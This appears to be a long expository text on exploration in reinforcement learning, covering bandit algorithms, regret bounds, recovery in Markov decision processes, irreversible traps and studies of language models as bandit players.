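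Continued exploration can lose more reward than abandoning the best arm does. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated several standard rules on problems with five arms and noisy rewards, as a baseline for language models. The greedy agent never pulled the best arm again after round 50 in 16 of 64 runs, while an agent that chose at random 10% of the time returned to it in every run. Over 300 rounds, however, the greedy agent averaged a reward of 1.01 per round and the exploring agent 0.90. The exploring agent therefore recovered better in its behaviour but worse in its payoff, at least over that horizon.

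An agent can start with estimates that are too high instead of choosing at random. Suppose it credits every arm with $c$ imaginary wins, so that an arm with $w$ wins in $n$ pulls has an estimate of $(c+w)/(c+n)$. All estimates start at 1, and even a greedy agent tries every arm until losses have lowered that arm's estimate enough. A single early loss now matters little, since with $c=5$ it only lowers the estimate to 5/6.

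An agent that starts each arm with $c$ imaginary wins can still abandon the better arm for good. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this happens only if the better arm's estimate drops below 0.5, roughly where the other arm's estimate ends up. The better arm's real losses must then exceed its real wins by $c+1$ at some point. The chance of this is at most $(0.4/0.6)^{c+1}$, which is about 9% with five imaginary wins and 1% with ten. Adding more imaginary wins lowers the chance, though never to zero, and makes the agent spend longer on bad arms.

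### Upper confidence bounds

The head start would last if it grew while the agent stayed away. That is the idea behind upper confidence bound rules, or UCB. For rewards between 0 and 1, one version from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ is the current round. The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality: the chance that an average of $n$ rewards falls short of the true mean by more than $x$ is at most $e^{-2nx^2}$. Putting the bonus in for $x$ gives $t^{-4}$. The sum is therefore almost always at least as high as the arm's true mean, even after bad luck.

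Each pull of an arm shrinks its bonus. While the agent pulls other arms, $n_i$ stays the same and $\ln t$ keeps growing, so the arm's bonus rises without limit. Eventually the bonus outweighs any deficit in the arm's average, and the agent pulls the arm again.

Suppose an arm's average is 0.5 below the leader's after $n$ pulls. Ignoring the leader's bonus, the agent returns to the arm when $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ exceeds 0.5, which happens once $t$ passes $e^{n/8}$.

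| Pulls so far | Agent returns after about round |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12 |
| 40 | 148 |
| 60 | 1,808 |
| 80 | 22,026 |
| 100 | 268,337 |

Each further pull of the worse arm multiplies the round number of the next return by $e^{1/8}$, or about 1.13. The agent has pulled that arm about 55 times by round 1,000 and about 110 times by round one million. In general, for a gap of $g$, the next return after $n$ pulls comes at round $e^{ng^2/2}$, so the agent returns much more often to an arm that is only slightly behind.

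The leader's own bonus delays these returns. At round 1,000 it is still about 0.12, which cuts the 55 pulls to 36, but by round one million it has little effect.

Early bad luck does little damage under UCB because an arm with few pulls has a large exploration bonus. Suppose the better of two arms loses its first five pulls while the other averages 0.5. A greedy agent would never return to the better arm, but a UCB agent tries it again at about round 23.

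Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem limits the expected regret of this version to

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \left(\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta_i} + 2\right)$$

Regret thus grows with the logarithm of time, and the loss per round goes to zero. With a gap of 0.5, the bound after a thousand rounds is about 113, compared with a regret of 500 for an agent that always pulls the worse arm. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is larger than that agent's regret until about round 7,100, so it is uninformative before then.

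### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, returns to neglected arms by chance, with a probability that depends on the evidence. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true mean. In each round it draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For win-or-lose arms, it can begin by treating every win rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses on an arm, its belief about that arm's win rate is a beta distribution with parameters $w+1$ and $l+1$.

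The agent thereby pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given what it has seen. In the example where the arms have 600, 400 and two wins, these probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The agent almost never pulls the second arm and uses nearly a fifth of its pulls to learn about the third.

Suppose the agent knows that one arm's win rate is 0.5, and the other arm's only pull was a loss. A win rate drawn from the agent's belief about the second arm exceeds 0.5 with probability $0.5^2$, so the agent will try that arm again after four rounds on average. After five straight losses, the probability is $0.5^6$ and the average wait is 64 rounds. Each further loss doubles the average wait. But the belief doesn't change while the agent stays away, so the chance of a return doesn't shrink between visits.

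Kveton and colleagues used randomness in a similar way to fix their own failing learner. For every real reward, they added equal numbers of invented wins and losses to the arm's history before resampling. Even an arm with only real losses then occasionally produces a high sample, and regret grows logarithmically.

*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes, in expectation, at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy, including one designed for the particular prior and number of rounds. A mistake is a pull of any arm but the best. A better rule could therefore at most halve the expected number of mistakes. The result requires that the arms be independent and that an arm change only when the agent pulls it. It settles a conjecture from 2014, and an early version of GPT-5.6 produced the proof.

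The factor of two arises because Thompson sampling chooses at random. Suppose one round remains, and the agent gives one arm a 90% chance of being the best and the other 10%. A greedy agent picks the first arm and is wrong 10% of the time. Thompson sampling is wrong 18% of the time: 9% from picking the first arm when the second is best, and 9% from picking the second when the first is best. As the agent becomes more certain, the ratio of the two error rates approaches two.

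The theorem averages over problems drawn from the agent's prior, so its guarantee is weaker for an agent whose prior is badly wrong. It also concerns the number of mistakes rather than their size, so choosing an arm that is worse by 0.01 counts as much as choosing one that is worse by 0.5.

### Why the retries never end

Both rules keep returning to arms that really are bad. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that this is unavoidable for any rule that does well on every problem of this kind. More precisely, if a rule's regret grows more slowly than any power of $n$ on every problem, then

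$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{R(n)}{\ln n} \ge \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i, \mu^*)}$$

For win-or-lose arms, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. It measures how easy it is to distinguish a win rate of $p$ from one of $q$ using data.

After $s$ pulls, an arm has won half the time, while the leader wins 60%. The arm's true win rate could still be just above 0.6. The chance of such bad luck is roughly $e^{-s\,\mathrm{kl}}$. If the agent then stopped pulling an arm that was actually better, it would lose a fixed amount per round, so its expected loss over $n$ rounds would be proportional to $n e^{-s\,\mathrm{kl}}$. To keep this loss from growing with $n$, the agent must pull the arm about $\ln n/\mathrm{kl}$ times.

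For win rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204, and the agent needs about $49 \ln n$ pulls of the worse arm, or about 680 in the first million rounds and another 340 in the next 999 million. To recover from any run of bad luck, an agent must therefore keep retrying forever, but less and less often, and its regret per round still falls to zero.

Dropping an arm permanently can be sound when the number of rounds $T$ is known in advance. The two-arm algorithm that does this once the confidence intervals separate can set the chance of a wrong decision so low that the expected loss from it over $T$ rounds is negligible. Without a known end, any fixed chance of error eventually leads to a larger expected loss than further retries would have. The argument also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which limits the loss from one more try. Unbounded losses require different rules.

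### Gains that lie behind a loss

At the fork between Left and Right, going right always gives a reward of $-0.5$ and then 1, a discounted return of 0.4, while going left gives 0.1. The Q-learning agent underestimates Right because the later reward reaches the estimate at the fork only gradually, not because of bad luck.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and all values start at zero. After $k$ visits, the agent values the corridor at $1-0.9^k$. On visit $n$ it moves its estimate for Right a tenth of the way towards $-0.5 + 0.9(1-0.9^{n-1})$, because it updates the fork before it collects the 1 again. Solving this step by step gives the value of Right after $n$ visits:

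$$Q_n = 0.4\,(1-0.9^n) - 0.1\,n\,(0.9^n)$$

The first part is what an agent would learn if it credited Right with the whole return each time. The second is the reduction from learning about the corridor at the same time. The estimate is $-0.05$ after one visit and keeps falling, to $-0.131$ after the fifth, although each of those trips was worth four times as much as a trip to the left. It rises from the seventh visit, turns positive at visit 15 and passes Left's value of 0.1 at visit 20.

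A greedy agent that has tried Right once never gets that far. A few forced visits would not help either, because an agent made to go right five times would have a lower estimate than after one visit, and that estimate would be based on more data.

The agent's regret therefore depends on how quickly its exploration rule brings it to the twentieth visit to Right. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with 10% random choice goes right on 5% of trips as long as Right looks worse. It needs about 400 trips, and the 380 to the left add 114 to its regret. If the agent instead adds the UCB bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ to its estimates at the fork, it reaches the twentieth visit after about 40 trips. The theorems for UCB don't strictly apply, because they assume that an arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and the target for Right moves as the agent learns about the corridor. But the agent still returns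 to Right, because the bonus depends only on how often it has tried each side.

Optimistic starting values work even better here. If every value starts at 1, the agent starts out acting as if the corridor leads to a reward of 1, which happens to be true. Its estimate for Right then falls from 1 towards 0.4 but never below it, while its estimate for Left falls towards 0.1. The agent takes Left eleven times in all, then goes right on every later trip, without any random choice or bonus. In a maze full of dead ends that carry penalties, the same starting values would lead the agent into each one until its estimates fell.

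A longer corridor slows learning further. Q-learning propagates a reward back by one step per visit, so with ten steps between the fork and the reward, the first ten visits update the estimate for Right with only the loss. If the agent can also turn back at each step, a bonus at the fork alone may not be enough to get it through the corridor.

### Language models as bandit players

A large language model can play a bandit task if an experimenter describes the arms and past rewards in a prompt and asks for the next choice. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can learn about the arms only from the history in the prompt. This setup has no built-in exploration bonus or random draw, and researchers have asked whether models explore without them.

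*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test of exploration by language models, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. One arm won 60% of the time and the other four each won 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm after some early round in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, which the researchers called a suffix failure. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's average, and instructions to reason step by step. Without the summary, it failed again.

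Training on bandit problems raises a model's rewards but can make abandonment more common. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models, some on examples of UCB's calculations and some by reinforcement learning. In runs of 300 rounds, the seven-billion-parameter version chose the best arm 63% of the time before training and never abandoned it. After training, it chose the best arm 80% to 86% of the time, depending on the method, but in 4.7% to 9.4% of runs it never chose that arm again after round 150.

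These percentages represent three to six runs out of 64, and UCB also had three. UCB's failures are not permanent. Chen and colleagues used a small bonus, $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, so an arm that trails by 1 after two pulls is not tried again until about round 3,000, long after the simulation ended. A suffix failure in a short run therefore doesn't show whether the algorithm has abandoned an arm permanently or would eventually return to it.

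One trained model seemed to have lost the ability to return to an arm it had abandoned. Chen and colleagues had rewarded it for making the same choice as UCB, and in 98% of its written reasoning it used a formula much like UCB's, but with $\ln(n+1)$ in place of $\ln t$. The bonus in that formula depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it doesn't grow while the model avoids the arm. After a single pull it stays at about 0.42, whereas UCB's would have reached 1.19 by round 300. Among the trained versions, this model tied with the one that learned from worked examples for the highest average reward, but it also had the most suffix failures. Late in a run UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a model can match most of its choices without learning when to return to another arm.

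Early commitment also appears in newer models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, the models tended to pick one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, even though it was sometimes the worse one. UCB chose the better helper more often, but did not settle so heavily on either one.

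Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better helper reliably. Even after 25 questions with each helper, the worse one would look at least as good about a quarter of the time. A model that ends up with the wrong helper has therefore not necessarily explored poorly, and it gets only five fewer correct answers over the whole run. The models also hardly tested the alternative, which is better evidence of poor exploration.

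Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted a simple learning model to the choices of GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek. The estimated learning rates were low, and choices were nearly always as close to greedy as the fitted model allowed. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the LLMs still settled on one of them in at least 90% of runs under the least random setting. This did not reduce their expected reward, because the arms were equal. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, they chose the better arm at least 95% of the time. But the better arm was always the one labelled X, which the LLMs usually tried first, so the experiment does not show how they would have done after starting on the wrong arm. The LLMs also had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to reason.

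The labels on the arms can affect a model's choices as much as the rewards do. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), models chose among three arms that gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. When the labels were random strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB, while OLMo-3.1 32B had two to three times as much. When the researchers labelled the worst arm "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen3 incurred 71% to 90% of the maximum regret and Gemini incurred 17% to 27%. The early rewards from the arm labelled "Highest" looked acceptable, so the models had little reason to doubt the label.

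When Austin and colleagues also changed the rewards to $-25$, $-50$ and $-75$, keeping the gaps between the arms the same, the models explored much more. The researchers suggest that models learn from their training text to expect rewards on a certain scale. A greedy learner whose estimates start at zero would also explore more. If every reward is negative, zero is an optimistic starting value, so each loss sends the learner to an arm it hasn't tried. If every reward is positive, the first arm already beats zero and the learner stays with it. An early loss can therefore improve exploration when it makes the untried arms look better, even though the learner becomes less likely to return to the same arm.

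Some models fail to explore because they don't come up with new options to try. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant, or a good entry in an artificial table modelled on protein data. The models had no tools, and their only memory was a record of their past orders and readings. On the artificial table, 75% to 94% of the measurements ordered by Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 were repeats of earlier candidates, compared with 24% for a simple scripted rule. A tidy summary of past readings barely changed this. A list of untried candidates reduced the repetition, and on one set of real protein data it closed most of the gap between the scripted rule's final picks and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

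Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It repeated only 14% of its measurements and often chose a winner based on one lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 44%, which was closest to the scripted rules. On the artificial table, all five models made a worse final pick than the simple rule. On one of the protein sets, GPT-6.1 Sol's average pick was better than that of any scripted rule, but its lead was uncertain.

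More reasoning seems to help models interpret evidence more than it helps them choose what evidence to collect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills with a game in which one of four buttons usually turned red and the others turned red half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the odd one out. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from poor sampling by 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as the 46 human players, but every model sampled worse. Presses carried no reward or penalty, so loss aversion can't explain the poor sampling.

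A similar problem occurs when nearby options have similar payoffs. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple baselines that explore and exploit in separate phases beat the tested models on every task. In one search task, models often found a local peak early and spent most of their remaining tries near it.

An experimenter can also let an ordinary algorithm decide when to return to an option. Choi and colleagues studied groups of models that consult one another, and used a version of UCB that takes the situation into account to choose which model to consult. This improved performance substantially. When they instead gave the models the same information and told them to balance exploration and exploitation, the results were often worse than choosing a partner at random. Models may be more useful for proposing options than for scheduling retries. In *Should You Use Your Large Language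 Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models could suggest good candidates when there were very many actions and the actions had meaningful descriptions.

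## When the environment allows recovery

The agent can choose between Left and Right again on its next trip to the fork, however badly the last one went, and a bandit's arms always stay available. In most environments, though, an action also moves the agent, and its next choices depend on where it ends up. A bad choice can then reduce later rewards as well as the immediate one, because the agent may have to travel back before it can do better, or may be unable to get back at all.

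### The way back and its length

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it walks along a path. It can also jump into a pit, where it receives no reward and each attempt to climb out has a 1 in 50 chance of success. Getting out takes 50 steps on average, so one jump loses the agent about 50 in reward. That is 5% of the reward available over 1,000 steps and 0.005% over a million. If the walls are too smooth to climb, the agent receives no reward after the jump, however long it runs.

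In a *communicating* environment, such as the pit with climbable walls, the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. A *weakly communicating* environment may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, such as an entrance hall with a one-way door. In both kinds, the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting point. In a *multichain* environment, such as the pit with smooth walls, the agent may enter a region that it can never leave, and the best average reward may differ between regions. For this reason, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) uses multichain environments to model hazards.

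Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of how long the way back can be. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest, and count its expected number of steps. The *diameter* is the largest of these numbers:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \, \min_{\pi} \, E\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right]$$

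The pit with climbable walls has a diameter of 50, because getting in takes one step and getting out takes 50. The diameter is infinite if the walls are smooth. An environment with finitely many states is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

### How UCRL2 explores

UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues designed for communicating environments, applies the idea of upper confidence bounds to whole environments instead of single arms. The agent knows which states and actions exist, but not what they pay, where they lead or how large the diameter is. It works in episodes:

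1. For every action in every state, it averages the rewards so far and counts where the action has led.
2. It puts a confidence range around each average reward and each set of transition probabilities. Any environment that fits inside all the ranges counts as plausible.
3. Among the plausible environments, it finds the one that offers the highest long-run average reward, and works out the best policy for that environment.
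4. It follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it starts again with the new data.

The agent repeatedly calculates the value of each state, setting every reward to the top of its range and moving as much probability as the ranges allow from the worst next states to the best one. This way, it doesn't have to check the infinitely many plausible environments one by one.

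Because the agent plans, its optimism applies to whole routes, not just to the choice at the entrance to a long corridor. If it has never seen the far end, it assumes the maximum reward there, which raises the value of every step on the way. The agent either finds the reward or collects data that lower its estimate.

The fourth step keeps the agent from changing its policy too often. Each new policy may send the agent to a different part of the environment, and the move can lose up to $D$ in reward. The doubling rule limits the number of policies to roughly the number of state-action pairs times the logarithm of the elapsed time.

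### Why the diameter appears in the regret

Regret in this setting compares the agent's rewards with $\rho^*$, the best long-run average reward per step:

$$R(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, Jaksch and colleagues prove that UCRL2's regret satisfies

$$R(T) \le 34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent recovers its payoff whatever mistakes it makes early on.

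The values of any two states differ by at most the diameter $D$. An agent in state $y$ can reach state $x$ in at most $D$ steps on average, missing at most one point per step, and then carry on as if it had started in $x$. Landing in $y$ instead of $x$ therefore loses the agent at most $D$ points on average.

The rest of the bound comes from adding up small errors. After $n$ uses of an action, the agent's error about where the action leads is of order $\sqrt{S/n}$. Since the possible destinations differ in value by at most $D$, this error loses the agent up to about $D\sqrt{S/n}$ in reward per use. Over the first $N$ uses, the terms $1/\sqrt{n}$ add up to about $2\sqrt{N}$. The total is largest when the agent spreads its $T$ steps evenly over all $SA$ state-action pairs, which gives $D\sqrt{S} \times \sqrt{SAT}$, or $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

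This result limits how fast an agent's losses can grow over time, but it doesn't forecast how large they will be. With 100 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 9.5 trillion steps.

Every algorithm's worst-case regret must grow with the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a communicating environment in which expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $T$ is at least $DSA$ and the environment is not too small. A rough argument using a bandit with $SA$ arms gives the same growth rate. Each pull takes $D$ steps, so the agent gets $T/D$ pulls in $T$ steps, and each pull can gain or lose up to $D$ points. A bandit's worst-case regret grows as the square root of arms times pulls, multiplied here by the $D$ points at stake in each pull, which gives $D\sqrt{SA \times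 T/D} = \sqrt{DSAT}$. Apart from constants and logarithms, UCRL2's guarantee is worse than this by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, or about 71 in the example.

The diameter can also exaggerate the loss from a mistake, because it ignores the reward the agent earns on the way back. If the pit gave a reward of 0.9 per step, the diameter would still be 50, but a jump would lose the agent only 5. Later researchers therefore replaced the diameter with the *bias span*, the largest difference in long-run total reward between starting in one state and starting in another. The span is 5 in this version of the pit, and with rewards between 0 and 1 it never exceeds $D$. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presented the first practical algorithm whose regret has the best possible growth, with the span in place of $D$, without needing to know the span beforehand.

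### The price of the first steps

An algorithm whose regret grows slowly in the long run may have to run for a very long time before that guarantee applies. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate how long each algorithm takes to reach its best guarantee. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Boone and Zhang's algorithm needs $S^{40}A^{20}$ times the tenth power of the span. For 100 states and 10 actions, that is at least $10^{100}$ steps if the span is 1 or more. Zamir and colleagues' own algorithm needs about $S^3A$ times the square of the span, which is 25 billion steps for the same numbers of states and actions and a span of 50.

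Better algorithms can shorten the start but not remove it. Zamir and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an environment with diameter at most $D$ in which expected regret is at least $T/4$ as long as

$$T \le \frac{DSA}{32}$$

The result requires $D$ to be at least $4\lceil \log_A S \rceil$, which is 8 for 100 states and 10 actions. With a diameter of 50, the agent loses at least a quarter of a point per step for about 1,560 steps, or about 390 points in total. The formula has the same form as the number of steps in a search. If one action in one state leads to the reward, and each try takes up to $D$ steps, an unlucky agent needs about $DSA$ steps to find it.

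Some of this loss comes from searches that turn out to be pointless. In an example adapted from Zamir and colleagues, an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It can instead push at a door, which earns no reward and has a 1 in 100 chance of opening the door. The next room may give a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays, or it may give a reward of 1 once and send the agent back.

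Getting through the door takes 100 pushes on average and loses the agent 50 points. If the next room is good, the agent regains them in another 100 steps. If the room is bad, the points are wasted, but the agent had no other way to find out. Zamir and colleagues prove that any learner that does reasonably well when the room is good must lose points on this order when it is bad. An agent that knew the bias span was at most 0.5 could rule out the good room and never push. Without that knowledge, refusing to push looks sensible if the room is bad, but it loses the agent half a point per step forever if the room is good.

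### Doors that may be locked

UCRL2's guarantee requires that the agent can reach every state, and designers often break this condition without noticing. In a standard test problem, a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, and the states are all the combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination. The taxi can never get into 100 of these 500 states. An optimistic agent has no data on those 100, so it assumes that they give the maximum reward and keeps trying to reach them. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) ran a version of UCRL2 on the taxi problem in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, and its regret grew in proportion to time. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, because the agent loses reward by continuing to seek states it has never seen.

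Fruit and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called TUCRL, lets the agent temporarily stop looking for new states through actions that haven't revealed any. In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, once the agent has tried an action more than about $\sqrt{t/SA}$ times by step $t$ without discovering a new state, it assumes that the action leads nowhere new. The threshold rises with time, so the agent later reconsiders. With 100 states and 10 actions, the threshold is about 32 at step one million, so the agent rules out an action that it has tried 50 times without success. At step 2.5 million the threshold reaches 50, and the agent becomes willing to try the action again. After an early phase in which it may lose reward at every step, TUCRL's regret over $T$ steps grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and depends on the diameter of only the reachable part of the environment.

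These retries have to be more frequent than in a bandit. Suppose the door in the earlier example could have a 1 in 100 chance of opening, a 1 in a million chance, or none because it is locked. Fruit and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can both find the better room in reasonable time when the door can open and keep its regret logarithmic when the door is locked. An agent whose attempts grew only logarithmically in number could take time exponential in the diameter to get through a door that rarely opens. TUCRL's regret therefore grows with $\sqrt{T}$ when some states are unreachable.

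TUCRL's guarantee also assumes that the agent starts in a region where it can always return to its starting point. The algorithm therefore handles places that the agent can't enter, but not places that it can enter and never leave.

### Retries that take a journey

If the agent can reach every state, logarithmic regret is possible. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025), the two researchers extend the result of Lai and Robbins from bandits to all communicating environments. Any learner that does well throughout a class of environments, in Lai and Robbins's sense, must eventually have a regret of at least

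$$K(M)\,\log T$$

in each communicating environment $M$ of the class. The constant $K(M)$ is the lowest cost at which the agent can collect enough evidence to rule out every rival environment in which a different policy would be best.

Their example has two circular routes of five states each. The average reward per step is 2 on the inner circle and 1 on the outer one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The inner circle soon looks better to the agent, but the outer circle's true average might be 2.1. The agent has to go back to check, because steps on the inner circle give it no information about the outer one. To rule out an average just over 2 on the outer circle, it needs to spend at least about $2\ln T$ of its first $T$ steps there, or about 28 of the first million.

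Unlike a bandit player, the agent can't sample a single state on the outer circle at will. It has to travel there, and it must leave each state about as often as it enters. Gathering evidence with the least regret therefore means planning a whole trip, and $K(M)$ includes the regret from all of it. Boone and Maillard also found that if several good regions are tied, the agent must visit all of them, and the number of visits to each must grow faster than logarithmically.

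Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, then constructed an algorithm whose regret matches $K(M)\log T$ to leading order, so the bound cannot be improved in general. An agent in a communicating environment can therefore recover in both senses, because it keeps going back to what it has given up and the regret this adds per step falls to zero.

### Heaven or Hell

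None of these guarantees hold if a single action can cut the agent off from the reward. Experimenters often avoid the problem by resetting the agent after each episode, which frees it from any state it could not leave on its own. Dai treats a reset as an action and measures how safely an algorithm learns by counting the resets it needs.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why no learner can succeed without resets or some other help. An agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever.

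Let the reward be 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, counting the choice as the first step. Heaven is behind the first action in one possible environment and behind the second in the other, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in before it chooses. If it picks the first action with probability $q$, its expected regret after $T$ steps is $(1-q)T$ in the first environment and $qT$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so for any $q$ the expected regret is at least $T/2$, and therefore linear in $T$, in at least one of the environments.

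Waiting doesn't improve the guarantee. Suppose the agent can also wait, for a reward of 0.5 per step, and does so for $k$ steps before choosing. It loses $k/2$ in each environment while it waits, and then $T-k$ in the environment where its choice is wrong. The total over both environments is again $T$. An agent that never chooses loses $T/2$ in each. Permanent avoidance is therefore as good as any other policy by this measure, and it removes the risk of ending up in Hell.

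In an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1, an agent can find the better arm with a single pull, losing at most 1 unit of reward. In Heaven or Hell, one try reveals just as much, but the agent can no longer use what it has learned. It needs information from prior knowledge or a mentor before it chooses.

### Judging an agent from where it stands

Some researchers get guarantees without any assumption about the way back by changing the benchmark. They compare the agent with the best policy *from the state it has reached*, and not with the best policy from the beginning. Zamir and colleagues give one version, called $\gamma$-regret:

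$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( (1-\gamma)\, V^*_\gamma(s_t) - r_t \right)$$

Here $V^*_\gamma(s_t)$ is the highest discounted return any policy could get from the agent's current state. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns this total into a rate per step.

In Heaven or Hell, the best rate at the start is 1. An agent that picks Hell receives 0 and adds 1 to its regret. From then on, the best available rate is 0, which the agent receives, so its regret is still 1 after a million steps, whereas the ordinary measure gives a million. By this standard the agent in Hell is a success, since no action open to it is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

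$\gamma$-regret is much less misleading in environments where the agent can recover. Zamir and colleagues prove that in a weakly communicating environment, ordinary regret exceeds $\gamma$-regret by at most twice the bias span if $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$. For the pit with climbable walls, the difference is at most 100 points, however long the agent runs. They derive their bounds on ordinary regret from bounds on $\gamma$-regret.

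This kind of measure also depends on $\gamma$. Jaksch and colleagues point out that with $\gamma = 0$, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

### Agents that must try everything

*Asymptotic optimality* is a version of this standard for almost any kind of environment. The environment may change over time, depend on the agent's entire history and never repeat a state, as long as a computer could calculate its probabilities. Asymptotic optimality is defined by the gap, at each moment, between the agent's expected future reward and the highest expected future reward any policy could achieve from that point on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, this gap goes to zero with probability 1, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to zero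 with probability 1.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally" by this definition, which doesn't count past mistakes. But they prove that an agent guaranteed to meet this seemingly easy standard will eventually do almost anything it keeps having the chance to do.

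More precisely, for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The paper's title refers to one such event, the agent's destruction.

The theorem assumes that the agent's prospects in the true environment never converge to the maximum reward, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If they did converge, the agent could safely stop exploring. The asymptotically optimal agents that the paper reviews, one of which uses a form of Thompson sampling, keep exploring even then, so the conclusion applies to them without the assumption.

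The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times, although it keeps having the opportunity. A second environment could be identical until the eleventh try and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up a plan that would earn it the maximum reward forever. This violates the guarantee, which covers every computable environment. So the agent must try the plan infinitely often, and the same argument applies to every other computable plan.

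One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could never rule it out without jumping.

If each try has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is at most about 1 in 22,000. With infinitely many tries, its chance of survival is zero. A good bandit rule makes the tries rarer, but this only delays the agent's destruction.

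The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the event happens or it stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible in a fixed share of all steps.

The theorem allows that such an agent may never destroy itself because destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call that agent incapacitated. They reason that a capable agent in the real world always has some way to destroy itself, but they grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It also doesn't obviously suit an agent whose designers have blocked access to the only hazard. The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent may first try something destructive long after people have stopped using it. The theorem also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. A designer who can exclude some environments beforehand, such as those in which jumping off a cliff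 leads to endless reward, can build an agent that never jumps.

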